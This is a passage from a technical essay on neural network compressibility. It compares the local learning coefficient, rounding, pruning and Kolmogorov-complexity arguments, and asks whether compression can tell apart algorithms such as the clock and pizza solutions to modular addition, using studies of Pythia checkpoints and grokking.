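In one experiment, a small image classifier built this way reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary network, and its description was a third as long. Fewer than 1% of the motifs consisted of zeros, so a method that looks only for zeros would have achieved almost no compression. However, Mosaic-of-Motifs changes how a network trains, so the ratio measures how compressible a network can be made, not how compressible an existing one is.

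### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom the weights have to move before the loss rises. If they have a lot of freedom, a rough description of them is good enough. Measuring the LLC doesn't involve compressing the network.

Let w* be the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume follows the law

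V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant (not the pruning score), λ is the LLC, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which matters much less than λ.

Networks with two weights show what λ means. Suppose the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², so the loss forms a bowl. The settings within ε of the bottom form a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. Now suppose the extra loss is w₁², so the second weight has no effect. The loss forms a valley, the allowed settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the strip's by a factor of only 10.

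If the loss is bowl-shaped in all d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss, so their λ can be far below d/2.

Nobody can measure a volume in thousands of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate λ with a random walk. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps, each combining a push towards lower loss, random noise and a pull back towards w*. They then compare the average loss along the walk with the loss at the start:

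λ̂ = nβ(average L(w) − L(w*)).

Here n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the loss restrains the walk. In an ideal walk without the pull, each bowl-shaped direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), which adds ½ to the estimate, while a completely flat direction adds nothing. The estimate is therefore correct for both examples: 1 for the two-weight bowl and ½ for the valley.

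In practice, estimates are much less reliable. Urdshals and colleagues report that the result depends on β and that the theory behind the random walk doesn't cover all neural networks. For models with millions to billions of parameters, they got estimates in the hundreds, which they consider unrealistic. They set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 150 means that the walk visited weights with an average loss 5 above the trained model's, well outside the region of slight damage that the theory describes. They therefore compare estimates only within a single model's training, using the same settings throughout, and assume that the errors don't distort the comparison.

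The LLC captures freedom in the weights that rounding them one by one can miss, such as when several can change together without affecting the loss. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the LLC, because the loss has the same shape around the reordered weights. But the LLC doesn't account for patterns in the weights. If a network needs 59 weights to follow a wave exactly, the LLC depends on how precisely they must be set, even though a short formula generates them all.

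### From volume to code length

Urdshals and colleagues connect the LLC to compression through a two-part code, a standard idea in minimum description length. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who already knows the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a set of weights, then the data, encoded with the network's predictions. Better predictions let the sender encode the data in fewer bits.

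Describing the weights more precisely makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. The best compromise uses a tolerance of about 1/n, since n data points are too few to justify finer distinctions between weights. Weight settings that occupy a large volume get short codes, because specifying a large region takes fewer bits than specifying a small one.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code of this kind whose excess length is

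λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The comparison is with a sender and receiver who both know the true distribution of the data. In a bowl-shaped model with 1,000 parameters and a million data points, λ is 500 and the first term comes to about 10,000 bits. If λ were 50, it would be about 1,000. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that the data points are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness when the data is language.

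The theorem says that an efficient code exists, not that rounding achieves it. For rounding, they offer a less formal argument. Rounding to a grid confines the weights to a small cell, and the loss should stay within tolerance if the cell's volume is no larger than V(ε). This suggests that each of the d weights needs about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits, so for a fixed tolerance, the number of bits should increase in a straight line with the LLC.

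However, a cell with the right volume may still not fit. The two-weight valley is long and narrow, so a square cell must be small enough to fit its width. Rounding both weights to the same grid therefore takes about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, as in the bowl, whereas the formula predicts half as many because λ is half as large. Experiments are needed to determine whether rounding tracks the LLC in real networks.

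### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues ran that experiment on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published many checkpoints, or versions saved during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and found the critical n_q at a tolerance of ε = 0.5, roughly where the loss began to climb steeply.

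Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed finer grids. Over much of training the relation was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), though the fits exclude some checkpoints that don't follow the line. Urdshals and colleagues say in one place that the relation is linear in the number of bits and in another that it is linear in n_q itself. Only one of these can be exactly true, but both may look true over a narrow range.

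This is good evidence that the two measures change together as a Pythia model trains. It is weaker evidence that one reflects the other, because the LLC also rises with training, and any quantity that increased steadily might have fitted well. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the critical n_q against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves looked similar. Each line also follows one model through training, so we learn little from it about whether the LLC can predict which of two finished networks is more compressible.

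Other ways of damaging the same models gave less consistent results. Under factorisation, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. The results largely followed the expected pattern when random noise was added in proportion to each weight's size, but not when the same amount was added to every weight. For pruning, the researchers removed randomly chosen attention heads (the units that move information between words) and retrained the models for 1,000 steps. The resulting curves were so jagged that the researchers didn't compare them with the LLC.

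QuBD complexity and the LLC can even change in opposite directions as a network trains. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that the QuBD complexity of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model fell during training, while Urdshals and colleagues found that its LLC rose. These results are compatible. Random weights have no pattern, so their QuBD complexity is as high as possible, but a network that has learned little may not need its weights set precisely, so its LLC can be low. As the network learns, its weights can become more regular, which lowers QuBD complexity, and also need to be more exact, which raises the LLC.

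### Why did pruning disagree with the LLC?

Manning-Coe and colleagues also compared compressibility with the LLC on modular addition and found no relationship. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113, varied the size of the starting weights, and computed the pruning score and the LLC for each trained network. The result surprised them because they had expected networks with more freedom in their weights to be more compressible.

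Neither paper explains the conflict. The most convincing of several plausible reasons is that pruning and the LLC measure different things. In the two-weight bowl, both weights end up at exactly zero. Pruning removes them without raising the loss, yet the LLC is as high as it can be, because any movement away from zero raises the loss. In the valley, if the useless second weight is 5, magnitude pruning removes it last, although it adds nothing to the LLC. Rounding on a fine grid moves each weight only slightly, as the LLC's random walk is meant to do, whereas pruning may move a weight a long way. These examples prove that pruning and the LLC can disagree, but it is conjecture that they disagreed in the trained networks for this reason.

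The choice of networks may also matter, though this too is conjecture. Urdshals and colleagues followed single models through training, during which both quantities changed a lot. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared finished networks that had all learned the same task. If the LLC hardly varied among those networks, errors in the estimates could have hidden a real relationship. Their networks also started with weights of very different sizes, so the same amount of noise in the random walk may not have been an equivalent test for all of them.

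The two groups also measured damage differently. Manning-Coe and colleagues' score depends only on test accuracy, and it includes levels of pruning at which the network no longer works. Urdshals and colleagues stopped compressing when the loss had risen by 0.5. These measures can give different results because pruning can make a network much less confident, which raises its loss, without changing which answer scores highest.

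Finally, the task and the scale differ. After a network has solved modular addition perfectly, its loss can keep falling towards zero as its weights grow. The region around its weights may then be so flat that the LLC is hard to estimate. Language models never get their loss near zero. I don't know how to tell these explanations apart using only the published numbers, but rounding the weights of the modular addition networks, or pruning individual weights in Pythia, would show whether the method causes the difference.

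### One network, several ratios

The compression ratio of the example embedding depends heavily on the method. At a strict tolerance, pruning gives a ratio of about 1, factorisation gives 5 and rounding to 4 bits gives 8. Factorising the embedding and then rounding the factors gives about 40, provided the network tolerates the rounding.

A network's compression ratio depends on both the method and the tolerance, and changing the tolerance can even reverse a comparison between two networks. At a tolerance of five percentage points, network A from the pruning example has a compression ratio of 5, and network B has a ratio of 2.6. If we accept a drop of 75 points, we can remove 90% of B's weights but still only 80% of A's, so B's ratio rises to 10 while A's stays at 5.

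## Would an ideal compressor give two algorithms different lengths?

The answer depends on what the compressor has to preserve. If it only has to preserve a network's outputs, the shortest description is the same for every network that gives those outputs, whatever algorithm it uses. If it has to preserve every weight exactly, a short description of how to train the network is enough, and these descriptions can be almost identical for a network that uses the Clock algorithm and one that uses the Pizza algorithm.

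An ideal compressor here always finds the shortest description in a general programming language. Nobody can build one, because some candidate programs run forever and we can't always tell which. But we can work out what it would do, which helps us tell which differences in real compression ratios could come from the algorithms and which come from the compressor.

### Preserving the function

Kolmogorov complexity applies to functions as well as to weights. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints an object x, and K(f) for the length of the shortest program that computes a function f.

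K(f) depends only on the function, not on the network that computes it. If a clock network and a pizza network give the same answer to all 3,481 sums modulo 59, they compute the same function and so have the same ideal length, K(f).

For modular addition this length is tiny. In the programming language Python, the whole function is

`lambda a,b:(a+b)%59`

which has 19 characters, or 152 bits at 8 bits each. Only the number at the end changes with p. The description therefore consists of a fixed part plus about log₂ p bits for p itself, and a few more to mark where p ends. For p = 59, log₂ p is about 6 bits. For a p near one million it is 20 bits, while the full table of answers grows from 20,500 bits to about 20 trillion.

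Mistakes can make the description longer. Recording one wrong answer takes about 12 bits to identify which of the 3,481 sums is wrong and 6 bits to give the wrong answer. Whether it uses the pizza or the clock algorithm, a network with one mistake could therefore need up to 18 bits more than a flawless clock network.

### Preserving the exact weights

The compressor could instead be required to reproduce every weight exactly. Manning-Coe and colleagues' modular addition network has 174,193 parameters, which take about 5.6 million bits at 32 bits each. Ordinary lossless compressors shrink such files only a little. But a program produced the weights, and anyone who has it can run it again.

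We can turn this into an argument using only the definition of K(x). Let S be a training script that contains everything needed to train the network, except for a blank where the attention rate α goes (0 for constant attention, 1 for ordinary attention). The script includes a random seed, a number from which the computer generates the starting weights and chooses the training examples. The data takes almost no extra space, because the script can compute all the sums itself. Filling in α and running the script prints the weights w, so

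K(w) ≤ |S| + |α| + c,

where the bars mean length in bits and c is a small constant. If the script takes 10 kilobytes, including its arithmetic routines, |S| is 80,000 bits, about a seventieth of the size of the weights.

A network trained with α = 0 will learn the pizza algorithm and one trained with α = 1 will probably learn the clock, but their training recipes differ by a single character. If the receiver already has the script S, each set of weights needs at most |α| + c further bits, so their ideal lengths can differ by only a few bits plus a constant. If the receiver doesn't have S, that constant has to include the length of S, because only one of the networks might have a shorter description that doesn't use S.

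Conversely, someone who has S and the weights can recover α by retraining with one value after another until the weights match. As long as different values of α give different weights, the shortest description of the weights given S is therefore about as long as the shortest description of α. A network with α = 0.7316 needs a longer description than one with α = 0.5 because its setting has more digits, although the two networks may well run the same algorithm.

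This assumes that training is deterministic. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding, so the same script may not give the same weights. The starting weights must also come from a seed. If they came from truly random bits, the description would have to include those bits, and most of its length would record noise. The data must either have a short description or already be available to the receiver. This condition is easy to meet for arithmetic problems but not for the text used to train a language model. Decompressing the weights means retraining the network, which is allowed because Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time.

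### Preserving the procedure

We could also require the compressor to preserve the algorithm itself. The shortest program that follows the clock's steps would probably differ in length from the shortest one that follows the pizza's, but which is shorter would depend on the programming language. If the language can multiply complex numbers, the clock's main step is a single operation. If it has absolute values but can't multiply two variables, the clock program would have to build multiplication from other operations, so the pizza program is likely to be shorter.

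Under the invariance theorem, switching between two universal languages changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every object and is roughly the length of a translator between the languages. This constant hardly matters for a long object, but a clock or pizza program takes only a few lines, and the translator may be longer than either. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) calls this dependence on the language the main limitation of inference based on shortest programs, since on finite data someone could choose a language to suit any notion of simplicity.

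There is also the practical problem that we would need to know which algorithm the network runs before we could tell the compressor which steps to keep.

### Same labels, different logits

So far, two networks have counted as computing the same function if they predict the same labels. Shaw and colleagues use a finer definition, in which the function maps each input to its full list of logits. Under that definition, an ideal clock and an ideal pizza compute different functions, because the pizza's logits have an extra factor that depends on a − b.

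A compressor that must preserve logits therefore has two functions to describe, but their lengths are still close. In Python, the pizza's extra factor is

`abs(cos(w*(a-b)/2))*`

which adds 20 characters, or 160 bits, to the clock's formula. The pizza's logits have the longer formula even though the pizza avoids the clock's difficult step of multiplying the inputs. A short formula for the logits doesn't imply a simple procedure for computing them.

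Logits can also differ when the algorithm is the same. Doubling the weights of a network's last layer doubles every logit without changing how the network adds. Conversely, networks can produce the clock's logits, or logits close to them, without using attention to multiply.

These formulas describe ideal networks. A trained network with p = 59 has 3,481 × 59 = 205,379 logits, which all differ slightly from the formula's values. Preserving the logits exactly means preserving this noise too. Since the weights determine the logits, the training script is again a short description, and the same argument about α applies.

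Most compression experiments preserve neither labels nor logits but the loss, within some tolerance. An ideal compressor could exploit this freedom. Consider a program that adds the two numbers, gives the right answer a logit of s and gives the other 58 answers a logit of 0. With the usual loss for classification, its loss is

ln(1 + 58e^(−s)),

so we can match the loss of any accurate network by choosing s. For a loss of 0.01, s is about 8.66. The ideal compressor would replace the clock and the pizza with this same program and change only s. If a loss-based compression ratio does separate the two, it must be because the compressor can't make that replacement.

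### Networks with only one smallest form

For one family of networks, we can say exactly what remains after perfect compression within the family. These networks have a single hidden layer and use the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With one input x and h hidden neurons, the output is

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, builds on a theorem that the mathematician Héctor Sussmann published in 1992. Sussmann proved that some smaller network computes exactly the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds:

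- A neuron has an outgoing weight of 0, so it contributes nothing.
- A neuron has an incoming weight of 0, so it contributes a constant.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias.
- Two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Each condition suggests a way to remove a neuron. Take a network with d = 0 and four neurons:

2 tanh(3x + 1) + 1 tanh(−3x − 1) + 4 tanh(0x + 0.5) + 0 tanh(5x + 2).

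The last neuron contributes nothing, so we delete it. The third always contributes 4 tanh(0.5) ≈ 1.85, so we move that number into d. The second equals −tanh(3x + 1), so we merge it with the first. The result is 1.85 + tanh(3x + 1), with one neuron instead of four. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that reduces any network in the family this way to the smallest possible size. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons.

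The smallest network is also unique, except that we can reorder its neurons or write tanh(3x + 1) as −tanh(−3x − 1). If two tanh networks compute the same function, perfect compression therefore turns them into the same network. Any apparent difference in how they worked came entirely from neurons that one or both of them didn't need.

This doesn't prove that clocks and pizzas would merge in the same way. The theorem requires the outputs to match at every real number x, but a modular addition network has only 3,481 possible inputs. Different minimal networks can agree on finitely many inputs. For example, tanh(x) and tanh(2x) both output 0 at x = 0. ReLU networks also allow more variation, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover the clock's attention step.

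Trained weights almost never satisfy any of the four conditions exactly. Two neurons might have incoming weights of 3.001 and 2.999. Farrugia-Roberts therefore also asks how small the network can become if each weight may change by up to a small amount ε. Deciding whether a given size is achievable is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A fast approximate method gives an upper bound on the smallest size. This bound may be tight for one network and loose for another, so two equally compressible networks could appear to differ.

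Perfect compression is not the only setting in which the original network's size loses importance. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that many wide networks have narrow ones that closely approximate the same function. The method keeps enough neurons to match the layer's output and its derivatives up to order k at one point. With d inputs, this takes at most

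(d + k)! / (d! k!)

neurons per layer. For two inputs and k = 10, the limit is 66, whether the original layer had a thousand neurons or a million. But the k needed for a given accuracy depends on the original network's weights, so two networks with the same function can still get different limits. The theorem also excludes ReLU, because it needs smooth functions.

Musat reaches a function-level result by considering the size of the weights instead of the number of neurons. His theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Among all such networks that compute f, the smallest weight norm, measured in units of δ, approaches

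K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. The logarithm arises because each nonzero weight carries information mainly through its position. If there are s nonzero weights, saying where each one goes takes about log₂ s bits, so together they can hold about s log₂ s bits. A function with a complexity of one million bits needs roughly 50,000 nonzero weights.

This supports the idea that small weights indicate simplicity, but only for the best network. The formula doesn't give the norm of a particular clock or pizza network found by training.

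### Same function, different surroundings

A serious counterargument is that two networks can compute exactly the same function but differ in how well they tolerate small changes to their weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which reflects that tolerance, can then distinguish them.

A network with two weights can show this. Let its output be w₁w₂²x, the correct output always be 0, and the loss be the average squared error. If x² averages 1, the loss is w₁²w₂⁴. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the correct output for every x. Near the first, the loss is about w₁², so w₁ can move by 0.01 before the loss exceeds 0.0001. Near the second, the loss is about w₂⁴, so w₂ can move by 0.1. The LLC is ½ at the first setting and ¼ at the second.

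Murfet and Troiani (2025) develop this idea for computer programs in *Programs as Singularities*. They use Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal machine can run any Turing machine by looking up that machine's rules. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread entries in the table with some probability. Each program then becomes a point in a continuous space, surrounded by noisy versions of itself. Its LLC depends on how often misreadings change the answer.

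One of Murfet and Troiani's examples is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It moves right past each B, and when it reads an A it switches from "reject" to "accept" and stays there. Its table has six rules, each with five possible misreadings. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the 30 misreadings, a single error never changed the answer. If only those 24 entries can vary, the LLC is at most 6, compared with 12 for a bowl-shaped loss in 24 dimensions.

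The general rule is that a program that survives any C errors among d possible ones has an LLC of at most

d / (2(C + 1)),

if only those entries can vary. Programs that correct their own errors can therefore have lower coefficients. An essay called *Simple versus Short* also uses Turing machines with errors to argue that the learning coefficient reflects structure beyond the number of parameters that matter. Extra error-correcting rules don't always lower the coefficient of the whole program, however, because those rules can go wrong too.

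The LLC affects which program Bayesian inference favours. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each region of the space and updates it as data arrives. Suppose two programs both fit the data perfectly and have coefficients λ₁ and λ₂. After n data points, the probability near the first, divided by the probability near the second, grows roughly as

n^(λ₂ − λ₁).

If λ₁ is 6 and λ₂ is 8, a thousand data points favour the first program by a factor of about a million. In the two-weight network, ten thousand data points favour the setting (1, 0) by a factor of about 10 over the other setting, which produces identical outputs.

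The evidence that real pairs of algorithms differ in this way is weaker than the theory. Murfet and Troiani also examine a second machine for detecting an A, found by a random search over programs. It moves left after finding an A instead of staying put. They compare the two machines under one kind of error, a misreading of the entry that switches the state to "accept". Both machines respond identically, with a coefficient of ½ for that entry. They may differ elsewhere, but this comparison doesn't show that they do.

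The result also depends on how the errors enter. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running that part. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so its structure doesn't affect the LLC. They conclude that a program alone doesn't determine a single geometry. For a trained network, the natural choice is to vary its weights, but the same algorithm in a different architecture has different weights.

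### The function's coefficient and the network's

These results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Each setting of the weights has a local coefficient, and the learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest of these over all the settings that fit the true function. In the two-weight network it is ¼. The whole-model coefficient depends on the function and the architecture, not on the setting that training reached, so two networks with the same function and architecture share it even if their local coefficients differ.

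Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the model's coefficient to ideal compression. They use the Solomonoff distribution M, which gives each string of data the probability that a universal machine produces it when fed random bits. Strings with short programs get high probabilities, and −log M is an ideal code length. For n data points they prove that

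−log M ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where L is the average loss of the best weights on the data, λ is the model's learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. This resembles Urdshals and colleagues' theorem about two-part codes, but the left-hand side now involves every possible program.

The proof uses a program that imitates Bayesian learning. The program chooses random weights, at low precision at first, and adds digits to them as it produces more data. The rounding error at step t is at most 1/t², so the total error is at most π²/6 ≈ 1.64 however long the program runs. This adds at most about 2.4 bits to the code length. The universal machine can run this program, so the ideal code is at most a constant longer than the one based on the network.

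For modular addition, the ideal code can be much shorter than that. A sender can transmit the rule once as 152 bits of Python, and the receiver can then compute every label from its inputs without any more bits. The λ log n term keeps growing with the number of examples, and if the learning coefficient λ were 100, it would reach about 1,200 bits after 3,481 examples. That term reflects the bits needed to learn the rule through a particular space of weights, and an ideal compressor can avoid them by encoding the rule without using that space.

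The local coefficient applies when the description must encode a network close to a particular trained one. The two networks can then have different description lengths again, because the low-loss regions around them differ in volume.

Applying this to clocks and pizzas requires care because Zhong and colleagues' Model A and Model B have different attention rates, which training doesn't adjust. They therefore belong to different statistical models, and even the model-level coefficients may differ. The networks may also have different losses, in which case they don't compute the same function in the sense this theory requires. With a million data points, a loss gap of 0.001 contributes 1,000 to the comparison, while an LLC gap of 10 contributes 138. To isolate the effect of the LLC, we would need a clock and a pizza with the same architecture and almost exactly the same loss.

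### Compressors with limited languages

A practical compressor can't use every possible program. Methods such as pruning and factorisation each use a restricted language, and their compressed files are at least as long as the ideal description, apart from a constant for the decompressor. We can write the length a compressor produces as

practical length = ideal length + excess.

If the ideal lengths of two networks are equal, any difference between their practical lengths comes from the excess.

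The excess can depend on the algorithm. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, 44 neurons served a single circle, and a method that prunes neurons has to keep most of them. A compressor that could express Yip and colleagues' rule for the angles of such neurons would need only a few lines, plus corrections for any neurons that deviate from the rule. A clock that multiplies with attention has different weights, and pruning might leave more or less excess in those.

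Because practical compression is imperfect, it can distinguish algorithms that compute the same function. But the result depends on the compressor as well as the algorithm, so another compressor could reverse it. The excess also depends on factors unrelated to the algorithm, such as the number of circles or how untidy the weights are after training.

Shaw and colleagues try to remove this limitation. They look for ways to measure a transformer's description length that can take advantage of any regularity, starting from a two-part code. They call such a code universal if its shortest total length for any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. Up to a constant, this length equals the smallest possible value of

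K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)

over all computable functions f. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels Y when the receiver knows the inputs X and the function f.

They prove that transformers can approach this ideal as they grow. In their construction, a set of adjustable vectors at the start of the input stores a program, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. Describing a stored program then takes as many bits as the program contains, far fewer than listing the transformer's weights would take. A larger transformer can run programs that need more time or memory.

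This gives transformers a better measure of simplicity, but it doesn't make them easier to sort by algorithm. As the code improves, its shortest description of a function approaches K(f), which is the same for the clock and the pizza if we compare only their labels. The guarantee also covers only the best weights for each function. Other weights that compute the same function may have much longer codes, or no code at all in the simplest version of the construction. We could measure the code lengths of a trained clock and a trained pizza, but we couldn't use the theorem to interpret a difference between them.

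The constants are also a problem. Shaw and colleagues note that they become negligible only as the data becomes more complex. All the labels for addition modulo 59 take about 20,500 bits uncompressed, and an interpreter's description could easily take more.

Shaw and colleagues also derived a version of their measure that ordinary training methods can optimise. On an algorithmic task, it favoured a highly compressible, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights didn't find such solutions. Training that directly rewards a short description can therefore end far from the shortest one, and the excess length may still account for much of the difference in description length between two trained networks.

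## Which pairs of algorithms has compressibility separated?

Several measures of compressibility separate networks that memorised their answers from networks that learned a general rule, but these networks usually compute different functions. There is much less evidence that compressibility can separate two algorithms that compute the same function. That evidence consists of an unexplained pattern in networks that learned XOR, and a counting task in which two strategies need different numbers of neurons.

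### A lookup table against a rule

In a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of networks that do modular addition and of networks that can only memorise. The LLC is lower when the weights can change more without raising the loss.

Their networks, which had no attention, looked up embeddings for a and b, multiplied each embedding by its own matrix, added the results, applied GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and computed a logit for every answer. They trained five networks for each of five primes, the largest of which was 53, and estimated the LLCs with a random walk through nearby weights.

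To get memorising networks, they filled in a table with random answers, so that there was no rule to find. The only constraint was that (a, b) and (b, a) had the same answer. They then trained networks of the same kind on 80% of the table, for table sizes p from 5 to 40 in steps of 5.

The LLC of the adding networks grew in a straight line, at about 8p. Up to p = 25, the LLC of the memorising networks was close to 0.8p², the number of training examples, plus a constant. Without the constant, these laws give:

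| p | Rule, 8p | Table, 0.8p² | Table ÷ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 53 | 424 | 2,247 | 5.3 |

The value of 2,247 is an extrapolation, because the quadratic law fitted less well above p = 25. Panickssery and Vaintrob think larger networks would have continued to follow it. The two formulas cross at p = 10, so for very small p the table may be no more complex than the rule.

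The growth rates are more trustworthy than the values. In theory, a network with a single circle should have an LLC of about 4p, half of what Panickssery and Vaintrob measured. They suggest that their random walk explored solutions that use at least two circles.

The number of circles a network had learned made little difference to its LLC. At p = 53, runs produced between four and seven circles, but their LLCs were all within about 10% of each other. If each circle had added the same amount, a network with seven would have had an LLC 75% higher than one with four. Low-rank factorisation, which roughly counts the circles, would probably distinguish these networks. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the LLC to be unaffected by the number of circles only when the penalty on large weights is neither very strong nor very weak.

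### Complexity that falls as a network groks

A network that groks first memorises and then generalises on the same task, whereas a random table and modular addition are different tasks. Several measures of complexity fall as the network moves from memorising to generalising.

Liu and colleagues introduced the linear mapping number (LMN), which roughly counts how many different linear rules a network uses. They take two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line, checking at 21 evenly spaced points whether the outputs also change in a straight line. Each pair of inputs gets a score, which is 1 if the outputs change in a perfectly straight line. The scores for all pairs form a matrix, and the LMN is

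2^S, with S = −Σ eᵢ log₂ eᵢ,

where the eᵢ are the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with scores of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the LMN is 3.

Small networks were trained to add modulo 31, to combine reorderings of four objects, and to compute XOR on five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the LMN from the first hidden layer to the logits fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. For modular addition, the LMN was also measured from the embeddings and from the second hidden layer, where it levelled off soon after memorisation and did not reflect the later change.

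DeMoss and colleagues measured compressed file size by factorising the weight matrices, rounding the resulting numbers and passing them to an ordinary file compressor. They searched over settings for the smallest file that stayed within the loss tolerance ε. They tested transformers learning to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation, which discourages complicated weights, never generalised, and their compressed size stayed large.

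DeMoss and colleagues mainly used a generous tolerance, ε = 1. If a network starts out certain of every right answer, this tolerance allows compression to lower the probability it gives each one to about 37%. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, but it depended on the compressor. With rounding but no factorisation, the files were about twice as large, and the pattern disappeared in the addition and subtraction networks whose only regularisation was weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. With the file compressor alone, the size hardly changed during training.

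The most compressible networks were trained with a regularisation method that directly rewards low rank, so their small compressed size partly reflects that reward. This complicates the comparison between networks, but it doesn't explain the rise and fall within a single run, because the compressed size first rose despite the regularisation.

Later work confirms that complexity falls during grokking. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks, whose neurons square their input, to add modulo 53. On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on sums held out of training improved. Panickssery and Vaintrob had seen a similar pattern in a few runs.

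The size of the fall is harder to interpret. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) trained 500 networks on arithmetic modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. It tested whether the time a network took to grok depended on the change in its free energy, a quantity that combines the loss and the LLC. The trend was in the expected direction, but the fit was poor.

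Lakkapragada also mentions an exception, though he doesn't present the data. On a wave-fitting task, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a simple model that generalised. He attributes this to the wide network's many redundant weights. So when architectures differ, a lower LLC is not a reliable sign that a network has learned a rule.

### The effect of width

Cullen and colleagues also found that the final LLC rose in proportion to the width K of the hidden layer, although networks of every width learned to add. Doubling the width can therefore double the LLC without any known change of algorithm. This corrects the impression from Panickssery and Vaintrob's earlier experiments, in which larger networks had only slightly higher LLCs even though the largest had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest.

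The two groups used different activation functions, and Cullen and colleagues trained with a squared-error loss. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither group tested this.

For a typical exact solution in their architecture, Cullen and colleagues derive an LLC of

½K(3p − 1).

With K = 1,024 and p = 53, the formula gives 80,896. A loss that is bowl-shaped in every direction would give almost the same value, 81,408, which is half the network's 162,816 weights. Panickssery and Vaintrob's law gives 424 for the same p.

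The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking so far comes from measurements, and the formulas don't explain the fall. For a memorising network, Cullen and colleagues derive a value between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, here between 2,783 and 27,136. This is lower than the value for the rule, the opposite of the order measured in experiments. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and leaves out its weights. Cullen and colleagues note that the rule's value would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct neurons. To bring that value below the upper limit for memorisation, the network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons.

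### Different algorithms or different functions?

A serious objection to using any of these results as evidence that compressibility separates algorithms is that the networks being compared compute different functions. A network that has memorised its training sums gets most other sums wrong, while one that has learned the rule gets them right. The random table is an even clearer case, because its correct answers differ from those of modular addition.

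An ideal compressor that preserved only the function would also separate these networks. The experiments therefore show that compressibility can detect a difference between functions, but it may not have detected any difference between algorithms.

A fairer test would compare two networks that correctly answer all p² sums, one by storing them and the other by using a rule. Training on every sum would allow both solutions, though researchers would have to inspect each network to find out which solution it had learned. None of these studies made that comparison.

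Murfet and Troiani give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. They study programs whose code a machine sometimes misreads, and prove that the polynomial they use to describe the loss is bowl-shaped exactly when each entry in the code has an independent effect on the answers.

Suppose a program stores N yes-or-no answers in a table of N entries, and each entry can be misread in one way. Each misreading changes only one answer, so the entries are independent and together contribute N/2 to the LLC. A program that computes the same answers from a rule with d entries has an LLC of at most d/2, however many answers there are. If N is 10,000 and d is 100, the table contributes 5,000 to the LLC, while the rule's LLC is at most 50. In this idealised setting, the LLC separates the table from the rule even though they compute the same function.

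Real networks can also have different LLCs while giving the same answers. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the LLC kept falling after accuracy on both the training sums and the held-out sums had levelled off. They suggest that the network was simplifying its internal representation without changing its predictions. The network may have been simplifying a single algorithm, so we can't count this as a case where the LLC distinguished two algorithms.

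### Two rules for XOR

Liu and colleagues' XOR experiment may be an example of two rules that compute the same function. XOR compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applied digit by digit to 10110 and 00111, it gives 10001.

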